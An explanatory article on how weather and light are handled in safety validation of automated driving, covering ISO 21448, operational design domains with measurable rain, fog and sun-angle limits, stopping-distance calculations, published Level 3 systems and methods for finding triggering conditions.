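# Weather and lighting in the safety validation of automated driving: operational design domains, ISO 21448 and the evidence regulators accept

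## What has to be shown when nothing is broken

Safety validation means gathering evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the road. For cars that do some or all of the driving themselves, much of this work concerns weather and light, which can make a car unsafe even when it has no defect. Rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness each weaken one sensor or another, and a manoeuvre that suits a dry road can be a bad choice on a wet one.

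Suppose an automated system is driving a car west late on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the road. Glare washes out the camera's image of a car stopped ahead, so the software reports a clear lane and the vehicle does not brake. The camera and software both worked as designed, and a mechanic who checked every part afterwards would find nothing to repair.

This car lacks what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. SOTIF has its own standard, ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

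### Who has to respond to the weather

The level of automation determines whether braking was the driver's job or the car's. The usual scale runs from 0 to 5 and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, by SAE International, an association of engineers.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The system steers or controls speed at Level 1 and does both at Level 2, while a human driver watches the road the whole time and makes up for whatever the system misses. The rules for Level 2 systems on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, describe them as supporting a driver without replacing one. So at Level 2 it was the driver's job to see the stopped car and brake, even if the driver was looking at a phone. SAE International assigns the roles according to the system's design, so someone who neglects the road under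 adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role.

A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while engaged, including watching the road. A Level 3 system still relies on a "fallback-ready user", who may be doing something else but can take over within a suitable time. A Level 4 system handles problems itself, without relying on such a user. A Level 5 system does the same, with no limits on the conditions in which it can drive.

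The automation level applies to the feature that is engaged, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a motorway queue and at Level 2 ten minutes later. With that change, responsibility for handling sun glare passes from the system to the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only momentarily, but ISO 21448 covers it too.

### Stated limits and what happens at their edge

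Every driving automation system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD). ISO (2022) defines this as the specific conditions under which a given system is designed to function, and adds that "designed" here means "specified". The ODD is therefore the set of conditions the manufacturer has written down, which may be wider or narrower than those the car can handle. The conditions can concern place, time, environment or the system itself, such as its speed or the range of its sensors.

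If the manufacturer included low sun in the operational design domain (ODD), the car has to detect the stopped vehicle or drive slowly enough to cope. If the manufacturer excluded it, the car has to detect that conditions are now outside the ODD (an ODD exit) and respond. If nobody specified the angle of the sun, the car keeps driving toward it.

At Level 3, the normal response to an ODD exit is a transition demand, a request that the human take over driving within a set time. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, an ADS for roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, lists inclement weather among the unplanned events that require a transition demand. If the driver does not take over, the system must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre". This ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state to which a system brings the vehicle when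 it cannot continue and nobody takes over. ISO defines the condition more loosely, as a vehicle state that reduces risk when a trip cannot be completed. The UN's vocabulary is also shifting, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) substitutes "mitigated risk condition" in one table of the new ADS regulation.

A handover to the driver takes time, and when glare appears on a bend there may not be any. The United Nations regulation therefore also requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather and to stay below a maximum that depends on what its sensors can manage in the current conditions. At any speed up to that maximum, the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. A lane keeping system that ran into the stopped car would have broken this rule even if every part was working.

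### Faults and insufficiencies

When work on ISO 21448 began in 2016, car electronics already had a safety standard, ISO 26262. It deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in hardware or software, such as a broken wire or a programming error. It is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if everything behaved as intended. ISO 21448 removes that assumption and addresses whether the intended behaviour is itself safe enough.

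The overview of causes at the front of ISO 21448:2022 places weather within the scope of both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. Rain that seeps into a connector produces a fault, which ISO 26262 covers, while rain on an undamaged lens only degrades the image, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO concedes that the problems in ISO 21448 could also be read as systematic faults, which belong to ISO 26262, but it separates them because the remedies differ. Fault detection, for example, does not help a camera that has no fault.

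Both standards aim for the absence of "unreasonable" risk, which means risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context. They do not require that a car never crash. The acceptance criterion sets the level of remaining risk that the developer commits to stay below.

### From low sun to harm

The central term in ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, which covers both *insufficiency of specification* and *performance insufficiency*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes these as incomplete requirements and technical limitations of the system, respectively.

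In the winter afternoon example, the performance insufficiency is in the camera, which cannot record the sun and a dark car beside it in one usable image. There may well be an insufficiency of specification too. Suppose the system was required to detect stationary cars at 100 metres, but the requirement did not specify the lighting. Engineers could then test the system at noon, mark the requirement as met and release a car that fails every clear evening in December.

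An insufficiency has no effect until a *triggering condition* occurs. ISO defines this as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The chain for the example runs as follows.

1. The low sun (triggering condition) activates the camera's limited range of brightness (functional insufficiency).
2. The camera and its software deliver a picture of the road with no car in it. At the level of a single component, ISO calls this an output insufficiency.
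3. The vehicle holds its speed. This is the hazardous behaviour, and it creates a hazard, a potential source of harm.
4. A car is standing in the lane. The hazard now coincides with conditions in which it can hurt someone, and the combination is a hazardous event.
5. Nobody brakes or swerves in time, and people are injured. That injury is the harm.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) separates steps 1 and 4, which are easy to confuse because the sun and the stopped car appear together in the story. In its account of the model, an obstacle blocking the lane is the condition that turns hazardous behaviour into a hazardous event. A car that drives blind into the sun on an empty road has behaved hazardously but harmed no one. Estimating risk therefore requires knowing both how often the sun is low and how often a car is standing in the way. Multiplying the two frequencies would be wrong if they are correlated,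 as they might be where the evening rush hour coincides with sunset. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the standard requires developers to account for this dependence if they want to argue from a scenario's rarity that its risk is low.

Real vehicles often have more than one sensor, which lengthens the chain of causes. For example, the car might also have a radar that detects the stopped vehicle, but its designers might have programmed the software to ignore stationary objects that only the radar detects, so that the car doesn't brake for bridges and signs. The camera's weakness and this rule are each harmless without the other, so testing either one alone would miss the problem. ISO calls each of them a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

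At Level 2, harm also requires the driver to fail to intervene. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant with a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive while one triggering condition sends the car on a wrong path and another stops the cabin camera from detecting the inattention. ISO treats the inattention as foreseeable misuse, which the developer has to plan for. A low sun could conceivably create both triggering conditions by dazzling the cabin and road-facing cameras at once.

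"Hazardous behaviour" is a central term in ISO 21448, but neither that standard nor ISO 26262 defines it. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* by tracing how the definitions depend on one another. Readers can't work out the meaning from the causes of hazardous behaviour either, because the definitions of triggering condition and functional insufficiency already use the term. Putze and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose starting from harm. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. They add that the behaviour need not be an action, so the definition covers failing to slow down, as in the winter afternoon example.

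In their own illustration, which also involves weather, a truck ahead carries plates of ice on its roof. The automated car's sensors detect the load poorly (a performance insufficiency), so the car does not increase its distance. Its designers also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for falling loads (an insufficiency of specification). Both standards define harm as injury to people only, so ice that just dents the bonnet would not count as harm.

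The gap in the definitions matters little when discussing a single case, where everyone can see what went wrong, but it matters more when a developer wants to count hazardous behaviours per million kilometres and two teams use different criteria for what counts.

### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 classifies the scenarios a vehicle may meet by whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

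| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The combination of low sun and stopped cars starts in Area 3 and moves to Area 2 once a test driver or an analyst finds it. If the engineers then add a sensor that copes with glare, and tests confirm that it works, the scenario moves to Area 1. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas, though finding unknown scenarios will enlarge Area 2 for a while.

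"Small" here refers to the number of scenarios, which Reichenbächer and colleagues stress is different from the risk. One common and deadly scenario can outweigh a thousand rare and mild ones, so a safety argument has to account for probability and severity as well. The two hazardous areas also need different evidence. Developers can assess known scenarios directly, but for unknown ones they have to argue from statistics that whatever remains undiscovered is rare enough.

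Nobody can observe how large Area 3 is. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard provides no method or metric for determining the size of the hazardous set. The standard instead offers 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* objects that the standard has developers proceed by trial and iteration but still relies on their specifications being complete enough before the vehicle goes on sale. That is difficult to achieve for weather. Sun angle, a wet surface, spray from a truck and a dirty windscreen are each easy to write down, but they have far too many combinations to list, and some will turn up only in use.

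### The order of work

Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard set out the activities. The third column applies them to the example.

| Clause | Activity | For low sun and a stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specification and design | Describe the function, its ODD and the known limits of its sensors |
| 6 | Hazards | Work out what a failure to brake could cause, and set acceptance criteria |
| 7 | Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Discover that glare can hide a car from the camera |
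| 8 | Functional modifications | Improve the sensing, restrict when the system may drive, or hand control to the driver |
| 9 | Verification and validation strategy | Choose the tests and the validation targets |
| 10 | Known scenarios | Test with stopped cars in low sun |
| 11 | Unknown scenarios | Look for dangerous combinations that nobody predicted |
| 12 | Achievement of SOTIF | Weigh the evidence and recommend for or against release |
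| 13 | Operation | Watch the vehicles in use and reopen the analysis when something new appears |

Each change under clause 8 alters the specification, so the developer has to return to clause 5. Work on clause 13 starts earlier than its place in the table suggests, because the developer has to define the monitoring process before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that, to show compliance, a developer must meet the objectives of the clauses and document the proof in prescribed "work products". These documents can later supply evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

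### The 2019 text and the coming revision

The predecessor of the 2022 edition, sometimes mistakenly called a draft, was a Publicly Available Specification, an interim form of ISO publication, published in January 2019. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) concentrated on emergency braking and on Levels 1 and 2. It stated that it could be considered for higher levels, but that these might need additional measures. It covered work only up to release and had no clause on vehicles in use.

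The 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added clause 13. It also replaced the 2019 term "triggering event" with "triggering condition", a change that matters particularly for weather. ISO now defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time, which poorly describes fog that thickens over ten minutes. A note to the definition of "triggering condition" allows for several conditions that build up gradually.

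Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to the *Road vehicles* project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. ISO lists it as the future replacement for the 2022 edition. On 3 July 2026 ISO opened a study of a working draft, an early stage, with the published scope unchanged, so the 2022 edition remains the one to work from. The standard's vocabulary may also change because it borrows terms such as harm and risk from the first part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which has had a new working draft since March 2026.

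## Writing weather and light limits that can be measured

To be measurable, a weather limit in an operational design domain needs a quantity, a unit, a boundary and a way of measuring, for example "rainfall of up to 2.5 millimetres per hour, averaged over one minute at the vehicle". "Fair weather only" gives drivers a rough idea of what to expect, but engineers can't test it because it is unclear whether conditions such as drizzle count.

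The international standard for writing such limits is ISO 34503:2023. It applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4 and builds on PAS 1883, a specification from BSI, the British national standards body. Khastgir (2020) wrote the first edition of PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, with a steering group that included the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying ISO 34503 and removed the content that ISO 34503 superseded, so a developer should check the 2020 boundaries given below against the current texts.

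### The attributes and their units

ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions into scenery, dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself) and environmental conditions, which include weather and light. The attributes in this table come from ISO 34503, and the units and boundaries come from the 2020 edition of PAS 1883.

| Attribute | What to state | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | Temperature of the outside air | None; optional in PAS 1883 |
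| Wind | Mean speed in m/s over a stated interval (ideally 2 to 10 minutes), plus the gust, which is the highest 3-second average | Optional Beaufort classes, such as strong breeze from 10.8, gale from 17.2 and hurricane force from 32.7 |
| Rainfall | Rate in mm/h, with the interval and area of the average | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | Visibility, where snow alone reduces it | Light above 1 km, moderate 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
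| Particulates | Type (marine particles, fog or mist, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash) and meteorological optical range in metres | None |
| Illumination | Illuminance in lux, the sun's elevation and position, cloud cover in oktas (eighths of the sky), artificial light | Day above 2,000 lx, night below 1 lx, low ambient light in between |

A rainfall limit needs an averaging interval because rain varies within seconds. Suppose a shower falls at 60 mm/h for one minute, followed by nine dry minutes. The one-minute average is 60 mm/h, or violent rain. The ten-minute average is 6 mm/h, or moderate rain, and the average over an hour with no other rain is 1 mm/h, or light rain. A developer who leaves out the interval could truthfully put this shower in any of the three classes. Area causes the same problem, because a weather radar averages over a square that may be kilometres wide,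 while the car drives through one corner of it. According to *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, BSI's scope for the new guide, the guide will include detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

Snowfall rates are difficult to measure, so Khastgir uses visibility as judged by a person instead. Khastgir adds that the harm may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. For example, a camera lens can ice over in snow that a human observer would call light.

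Air temperature has its own clause in ISO 34503, whereas Khastgir treated it as optional, along with surface temperature, hail and freezing rain. It is useful mainly as a warning of ice, but an imperfect one because a road surface can be colder than the air above it.

### Fog and the meteorological optical range

Visibility in the everyday sense depends on who is looking and at what, whereas the meteorological optical range (MOR) is based on how the atmosphere dims a lamp's beam. Khastgir defines it as the distance through the atmosphere that reduces the light in a parallel beam from an incandescent lamp, at a colour temperature of 2,700 kelvin, to 5 per cent of its original value.

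In uniform fog, each metre of air removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. The extinction coefficient σ expresses that loss per metre, and the share of light left after a distance x is

e^(−σx)

Setting this share to 0.05 gives the MOR:

MOR = ln 20 / σ ≈ 3 / σ

Fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre has a meteorological optical range (MOR) of about 100 metres. After 50 metres in the same fog, about 22 per cent of the beam remains.

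The MOR describes the air, so a developer can't read a sensor's range directly from it. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which must travel to the target and back. If the pulses faded at the same rate as the lamp's light, a car 100 metres away in this fog would return at most 0.25 per cent of their light (5 per cent of 5 per cent), before counting what the target absorbs or scatters elsewhere. In practice the rate differs, because it depends on the laser's wavelength and on the size and composition of the particles. Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A developer who writes "MOR of at least 200 metres" still has to measure how far each sensor detects a car, a pedestrian or a lost tyre at that value.

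### Daylight, sun angle and glare

Illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, is measured in lux and separates day from night reasonably well. However, PAS 1883 sets the upper limit for night at 1 lx, and a motorway under street lamps can easily exceed that at midnight.

Glare depends on the direction of the light, which a lux reading doesn't record. If two cars pass each other on an east–west road just before sunset, a light meter on the road between them gives one reading for both, but only the westbound car has the sun in its forward camera. At noon the reading would be much higher, but neither car would have a glare problem. Headlights on a dark road can also dazzle a camera, at an illuminance far below any daytime level.

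Khastgir therefore has developers describe daylight by the sun's elevation (its angle above the horizon) and by whether the sun is in front of the vehicle, behind it or to one side. An illustrative limit might exclude driving when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon and within 30° of the direction of travel, unless the sky is overcast. Software can calculate both angles from the date, time, position and heading, but it cannot calculate cloud cover from them. It also has to allow for hills, because a 5 per cent climb tilts a camera up by about 3°, so a higher sun can shine into it. At London's latitude at the equinox, the sun takes a little over an hour to sink from 10° to the horizon, and a westbound commuter could not use the system during that time under this limit.

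### Allowing, excluding and attaching conditions

ISO 34503 provides for inclusive, exclusive and conditional statements. Khastgir gives a plain-English form for each. Inclusive statements begin with "we allow" and exclusive statements with "we do not allow". Conditional statements make one attribute depend on another, for example by allowing a system to drive on motorways except in rain. A yes-or-no checklist of attributes is easier to fill in but cannot express this dependence.

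In Khastgir's other conditional example, a system's maximum speed is 70 mph without rain and 40 mph in rain. The 2022 draft of ISO 34503, which DIN's committee put to a vote, uses the same numbers but in km/h.

Under these rules, a developer who allows a broad attribute also allows everything beneath it, so an ODD that permits "rainfall" without qualification permits a cloudburst. In an example from the DIN committee's draft, the ODD of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, has to specify that limit. The draft also calls for an objective measurement for every attribute.

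PAS 1883 includes the ODD from an off-road trial by the Capri project in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allowed wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, and light and moderate snow. The rain limit falls short of the specification's own rules because it gives no interval or area. The project also wrote its ODD both as a checklist and as text. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text omits this limit, so tests built from the text would have had to include deep snow.

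Mismatches like this are one reason to want an ODD that software can read. ASAM, an association that sets data standards for vehicle development and testing, started OpenODD for this purpose, and it was still in development when ISO 34503 came out. Shakeri (2024) writes in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* that ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 supply the vocabulary, OpenODD supplies a language for combining the words into statements, and the developer writes the statements for a particular system.

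Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center, gives an example with two attributes. Three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and two times of day make six combinations, such as a regional road in daylight. An ODD marks some combinations as allowed, so a program only has to check whether the current one is allowed. The same check can sort test scenarios into those inside the ODD, outside it and on its boundary, a use that ISO 34503 also describes. With a formal language, a program could have compared the two versions and flagged that they disagreed, but the Capri team would still have had to work out how deep the snow could be.

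### From detection range to a speed limit

Some of the most useful conditional limits concern speed, and a developer can derive them. A car that detects a stationary obstacle travels on at its current speed v during its reaction time t, then brakes at a deceleration a. The stopping distance d is

d = vt + v² / 2a

For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds covers 14 metres before it brakes. If it brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road, it needs another 64 metres to stop, for a total of 78. If it brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, the total is 110 metres.

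Now suppose that fog cuts the distance at which the car detects a stopped vehicle to 80 metres. Solving the equation for speed gives

v = a (√(t² + 2d / a) − t)

With the wet-road deceleration, this comes to 23.4 m/s, or about 84 km/h. A car that braked from 100 km/h would still be travelling at about 56 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

The limit would drop to 78 km/h if the reaction time were a full second, or to 74 km/h if the road allowed only 3 m/s² of deceleration. None of these figures includes a safety margin or accounts for a downhill slope, and the 80-metre detection range must hold even for the objects that are hardest to detect.

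Shakeri uses a similar method, starting from the rules. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h, its top permitted speed. The developer then works out how darkness, rain and other attributes shorten the range of the chosen sensors, and excludes the combinations that fall below 150 metres. In Shakeri's example, a car with only cameras may not drive at 130 km/h at night. With the illustrative wet-road figures, however, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 181 metres, so a car that detects obstacles at exactly 150 metres would have to slow to about 118 km/h. The regulation covers this case with a separate duty to adapt speed to the weather.

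With these pieces, "fair weather only" for an imaginary motorway system with a top speed of 100 km/h might be written as follows. All values are illustrative.

- We allow rainfall up to 2.5 mm/h, as a one-minute average at the vehicle.
- We allow air temperatures of 4 °C and above.
- We allow mean wind up to 10.7 m/s over two minutes, with gusts up to 15 m/s.
- We do not allow snowfall, or ice, snow or standing water on the road.
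- We do not allow the sun below 10° and within 30° of the direction of travel, unless the sky is overcast.
- If the range for detecting a stationary car is below 110 metres on a wet road or 78 metres on a dry one, the speed must fall to the value from the stopping formula. Below 50 metres we do not allow the system to drive.

### What Level 3 manufacturers published

The main public descriptions of Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, include no such list. In December 2021 Mercedes-Benz became the first car company to meet the UN requirements for Level 3, with a system for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The company's safety report, *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023, with text dating from 2019), restricts the system to "fair weather". It lists heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog and icy roads as conditions that can rule out its use, but its ODD section gives no numbers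 for them.

The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, set its own limits in the permit. It allowed Drive Pilot to operate only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and weather "determined to impact performance" of the system. In the online manual for the S-Class, Mercedes-Benz tells owners that Drive Pilot may be unavailable in darkness, at low outside temperatures or in precipitation. Steady light rain is therefore within the permit's limits but possibly outside the manual's, and "fair weather" could be read as including or excluding it.

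German regulators later approved a version of Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 km/h, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). With the wet-road inputs used above, raising the speed from 60 to 95 km/h increases the stopping distance from 43 to 100 metres, so the sensors need more than twice the range in the same rain. BMW stayed at 60 km/h but allowed driving in the dark, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. The short stopping distance at 60 km/h makes darkness easier to manage, although Mercedes-Benz limited Drive Pilot to daylight even when it had the same top speed.

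Both companies have since moved away from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz has dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, and from the revised EQS, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the system had been of limited practical use and expects to skip to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. The replacement is a Level 2 system, so the driver must again judge the weather. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop its own system with the 7 Series facelift in April 2026.

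China is moving the other way, though mostly through trials. The government granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). A machine-written summary in 新浪汽车's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026), which may be wrong, says the two approved models have top speeds of 50 and 80 km/h, run with designated operators and are not available to private buyers. BYD's new permit for 120 km/h, reported on 3 December in TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), covers testing but not sales.

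### Where written limits fail

The term "heavy rain" in the California permit is imprecise. In the PAS 1883 classes it covers 7.6 to 50 mm/h, a more than sixfold range. Because Khastgir lets developers choose other classes, even a reference to the specification does not fix the term's meaning.

Excluding weather that affects performance raises a different problem, because the limit is circular. To check whether the system refuses to drive outside its limits, a tester has to know where they are, and here only the system's own behaviour shows that. A limit based on performance can still be useful, because a direct check on detection range can catch a dirty lens or a mixture of spray and dusk that nobody listed. Mercedes-Benz monitors how well its sensors are performing as well as measuring the weather with dedicated sensors. Such monitoring fails when the sensor data give no sign of a fault,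 as with the camera that shows a clear lane when facing low sun. A limit on the sun's angle would still apply in that case, so a careful developer would write both kinds of limit.

Other limits are precise, but the car can't use them. Snowfall classes based on human judgement don't work in a vehicle where nobody is watching the road. An hourly rainfall figure from a weather station arrives too late, and the station may be several kilometres away. The DIN committee's draft requires developers to define attributes so that the system can be aware of them, so what the car can measure on board constrains the limits they can sensibly write.

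A car can also be within each single-attribute limit and still be unsafe when conditions combine. With the figures above, a car on a dry road in fog can do 101 km/h if it detects obstacles at 80 metres. On a wet road in clear air, it can do 100 km/h if it detects them at 110 metres. If a developer lists detection at 80 metres and wet roads as separate acceptable conditions, a car doing 100 km/h on a wet road in fog would be within both limits but unable to stop within the 80 metres. Khastgir tells developers to consider combinations, with heavy rain and strong wind as the example, but leaves them to find the ones that matter.

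Rain rate is also a weak limit because tyre grip depends on the water on the road. PAS 1883 lists wet roads, standing water and flooding as features of the road surface, separate from rainfall. Standing water collects in dips, and a road floods when water arrives faster than the drains can carry it away, so 5 mm/h may be harmless on one stretch and dangerous on the next. Flooded roads have already led to a recall in a driverless fleet. In the model example of a speed limit that depends on rain, the permitted speed returns from 40 to 70 km/h when the rain stops, while the road is still wet. Stopping from 70 km/h then takes about 57 metres, compared with 41 on a dry road. A limit based on the state of the road would avoid this, and Drive Pilot had a road moisture sensor.

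### Narrow limits or wide ones

A narrow ODD is easier to prove safe because there is less to test. PAS 1883 has 13 classes of wind, 5 of rain, 3 of snow, 3 of light and 3 broad classes of cloud. With "none" added for rain and snow, these give 2,808 combinations, though some are impossible, such as a cloudburst from a clear sky. Limiting the ODD to daylight, no snow, light rain at most and nothing above a moderate breeze leaves 30. Neither count includes sun angle, fog, road surface or traffic.

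A car with narrow weather limits will still meet weather outside them. ISO 34503 calls the conditions in which a developer means to deploy a system its *target operational domain*, and where this is wider than the ODD, the developer has to deal with the difference through other safety measures. At Level 3 that usually means handing over to the driver. On a showery day, a limit of 2.5 mm/h might produce several transition demands in an hour, each to someone who may have been watching a film. The DIN committee's draft permits a time qualifier, such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall", which would remove many of these demands. It would also put heavy rain inside the ODD for up to two minutes at a time, so the developer would need evidence that the car can drive in it.

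A Level 3 option costing €6,000 to €7,000 in Germany failed to meet buyers' expectations, which S&P Global (2026) attributes to limited usefulness and regular deactivation. Weather limits alone do not explain this. On most days, low top speeds, approved routes and the need for dense traffic ruled out far more driving than rain did, and BMW dropped its system even though it worked in the dark.

Lowering the speed as conditions worsen is often better than either extreme, because the car can continue through a patch of fog that would otherwise force a handover. The developer then needs evidence for each speed at its own detection range, which takes more work than proving one fair-weather limit. On a motorway, a car doing 65 km/h in fog may be able to stop for anything ahead but still risk being hit by a lorry approaching from behind at 90 km/h, which the stopping formula doesn't account for.

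## Finding the weather and light conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour

A developer who allows light rain in the operational design domain (ODD) still has to find out what can go wrong in light rain. Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, the developer lists the ways the system might fall short, works out which conditions could expose each one, and judges whether the system's response would be acceptable.

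ISO calls a functional insufficiency or triggering condition on the list "potential" until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Some entries come from experience. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) quotes a passage of the standard on problems already known from external information or lessons learnt, which can include those from vehicles in use.

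*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that triggering conditions are external to the system, while insufficiencies are internal. A developer can therefore improve the camera, but can address the rain itself only by keeping the car out of it.

### Where weather acts on the car

Weather can affect the sensors, the software that interprets their data, the planning software, or the brakes and steering.

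- **Sensor.** In rain or snow, some of a lidar's laser light bounces off the drops or flakes and returns to the sensor. This backscatter produces points where there is no solid object.
- **Algorithm.** Fog reduces the contrast between a grey car and the road behind it. The camera still delivers an image, but the recognition software can't pick out the car's outline.
- **Planning.** The planner receives no report of an obstacle and keeps its speed, although the camera can only see 60 metres ahead. Its speed is over-confident because nobody specified how far "clear" extends.
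- **Actuation.** The planner expects to brake at 6 m/s², but the wet road provides only enough grip for 4.

The remedies also differ, since a better camera does not improve grip. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) therefore examines a trajectory planner as an element with its own weaknesses. One general example is an incompletely specified following distance, which leaves the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

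### Low sun on a wet road at 80 km/h

The table follows one condition through the analysis. The detection range is illustrative, and the stopping distances use the same reaction time (0.5 seconds) and wet-road deceleration (4 m/s²) as the earlier speed limits.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The sun is less than 10° above the horizon and within 30° of the direction of travel, and the road is wet |
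| Insufficiency | Direct and reflected glare cut the camera's detection range for a dark, stationary car to 50 m; no rule links speed to sun angle |
| Vehicle behaviour | The car continues at 80 km/h |
| Hazard | The car needs 73 m to stop but can see only 50 m ahead; it would hit a stopped car at about 49 km/h |
| Countermeasure | Limit the speed to 60 km/h in these conditions, which shortens the stopping distance to 43 m |
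| Test | Drive towards a dark, stationary target on a wet track at 60 km/h, with the sun within the stated angles; the car must detect it at 50 m or more and stop in time |

The wet road contributes to the collision by reflecting the sun and reducing grip. On a dry road with the same 50-metre detection range, the car would brake harder but still hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h.

The test also needs a run with the sun just outside the 10° limit. At 11° the car may drive at 80 km/h again, so it has to detect the target at 73 metres. If it can't, the limit is too low.

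### Five ways to search

A table like this is straightforward to write once someone has thought of the condition. Developers can use several methods to find conditions, and each method misses different ones.

| Method | Starting point | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-theoretic process analysis | A crash to prevent | Bad timing and poor interaction between parts, including the driver | Physical effects unknown to the analysts |
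| Sensor physics | How a sensor works | Ways in which weather spoils a signal | What the whole car does next |
| Ontology | Structured lists of road objects and perception stages | Unusual pairings of the two | Anything absent from the lists |
| Probabilistic discovery | Recorded detection errors | Conditions that the experts overlooked | Weather that is rare in the data |
| Sensitivity analysis | Adjustable settings in a simulator | Which settings matter most, alone or together | Effects that the simulator leaves out |

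### Working back from a crash

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats a crash as the result of inadequate control. It suits ISO 21448 because it can identify wrong commands even when no part has failed. The analysis has four steps.

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a collision.
2. Identify the vehicle-level hazards that could lead to them, such as leaving the lane.
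3. List the commands that the system or driver can give, and ask when each would be unsafe, for example because it comes too late.
4. Work out how the system or driver could come to give that unsafe command.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) published a full example for the US transport department. They analysed an imaginary Level 3 system that keeps and changes lanes on highways, using a camera, radar, satellite positioning and maps. They combined STPA with a review of each component's known limits. To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 scenario variables, many of them from the coding manuals of the national database of fatal crashes.

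The analysis produced four vehicle-level hazards:

- leaving the lane or road
- moving into an occupied space
- stopping partway through a lane change
- interfering with a more important safety system

It also produced 59 potential triggering events from system limits, 22 from foreseeable misuse and problems at the human–machine interface, and 126 example countermeasures. ("Triggering event" is the 2019 term for a triggering condition.)

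Only about six of the 81 triggering events explicitly mention weather or light. In four of them, bad weather or low light can weaken the camera, reflections and shadows can hide lane markings or vehicles, a film of water can block the radar, and the camera may fail to detect black ice. In the other two, conditions change so suddenly that the car reaches the edge of its ODD sooner than expected, or the system delays a handover because it predicts that conditions will improve.

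The delayed handover is the kind of problem STPA is good at finding, because it can happen even when every sensor detects the rain correctly. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for a driver to take over. At 80 km/h, a car covers 220 to 330 metres in that time, so a system that waits for a shower to pass before requesting a handover can easily wait too long.

The crash database also led them to consider crosswinds, which a camera can't see. As a countermeasure, they suggest comparing the car's planned path with its actual path, which could also help on black ice. Some of the other countermeasures are little more than desired capabilities, such as a camera that operates in all weather, including snow and smoke.

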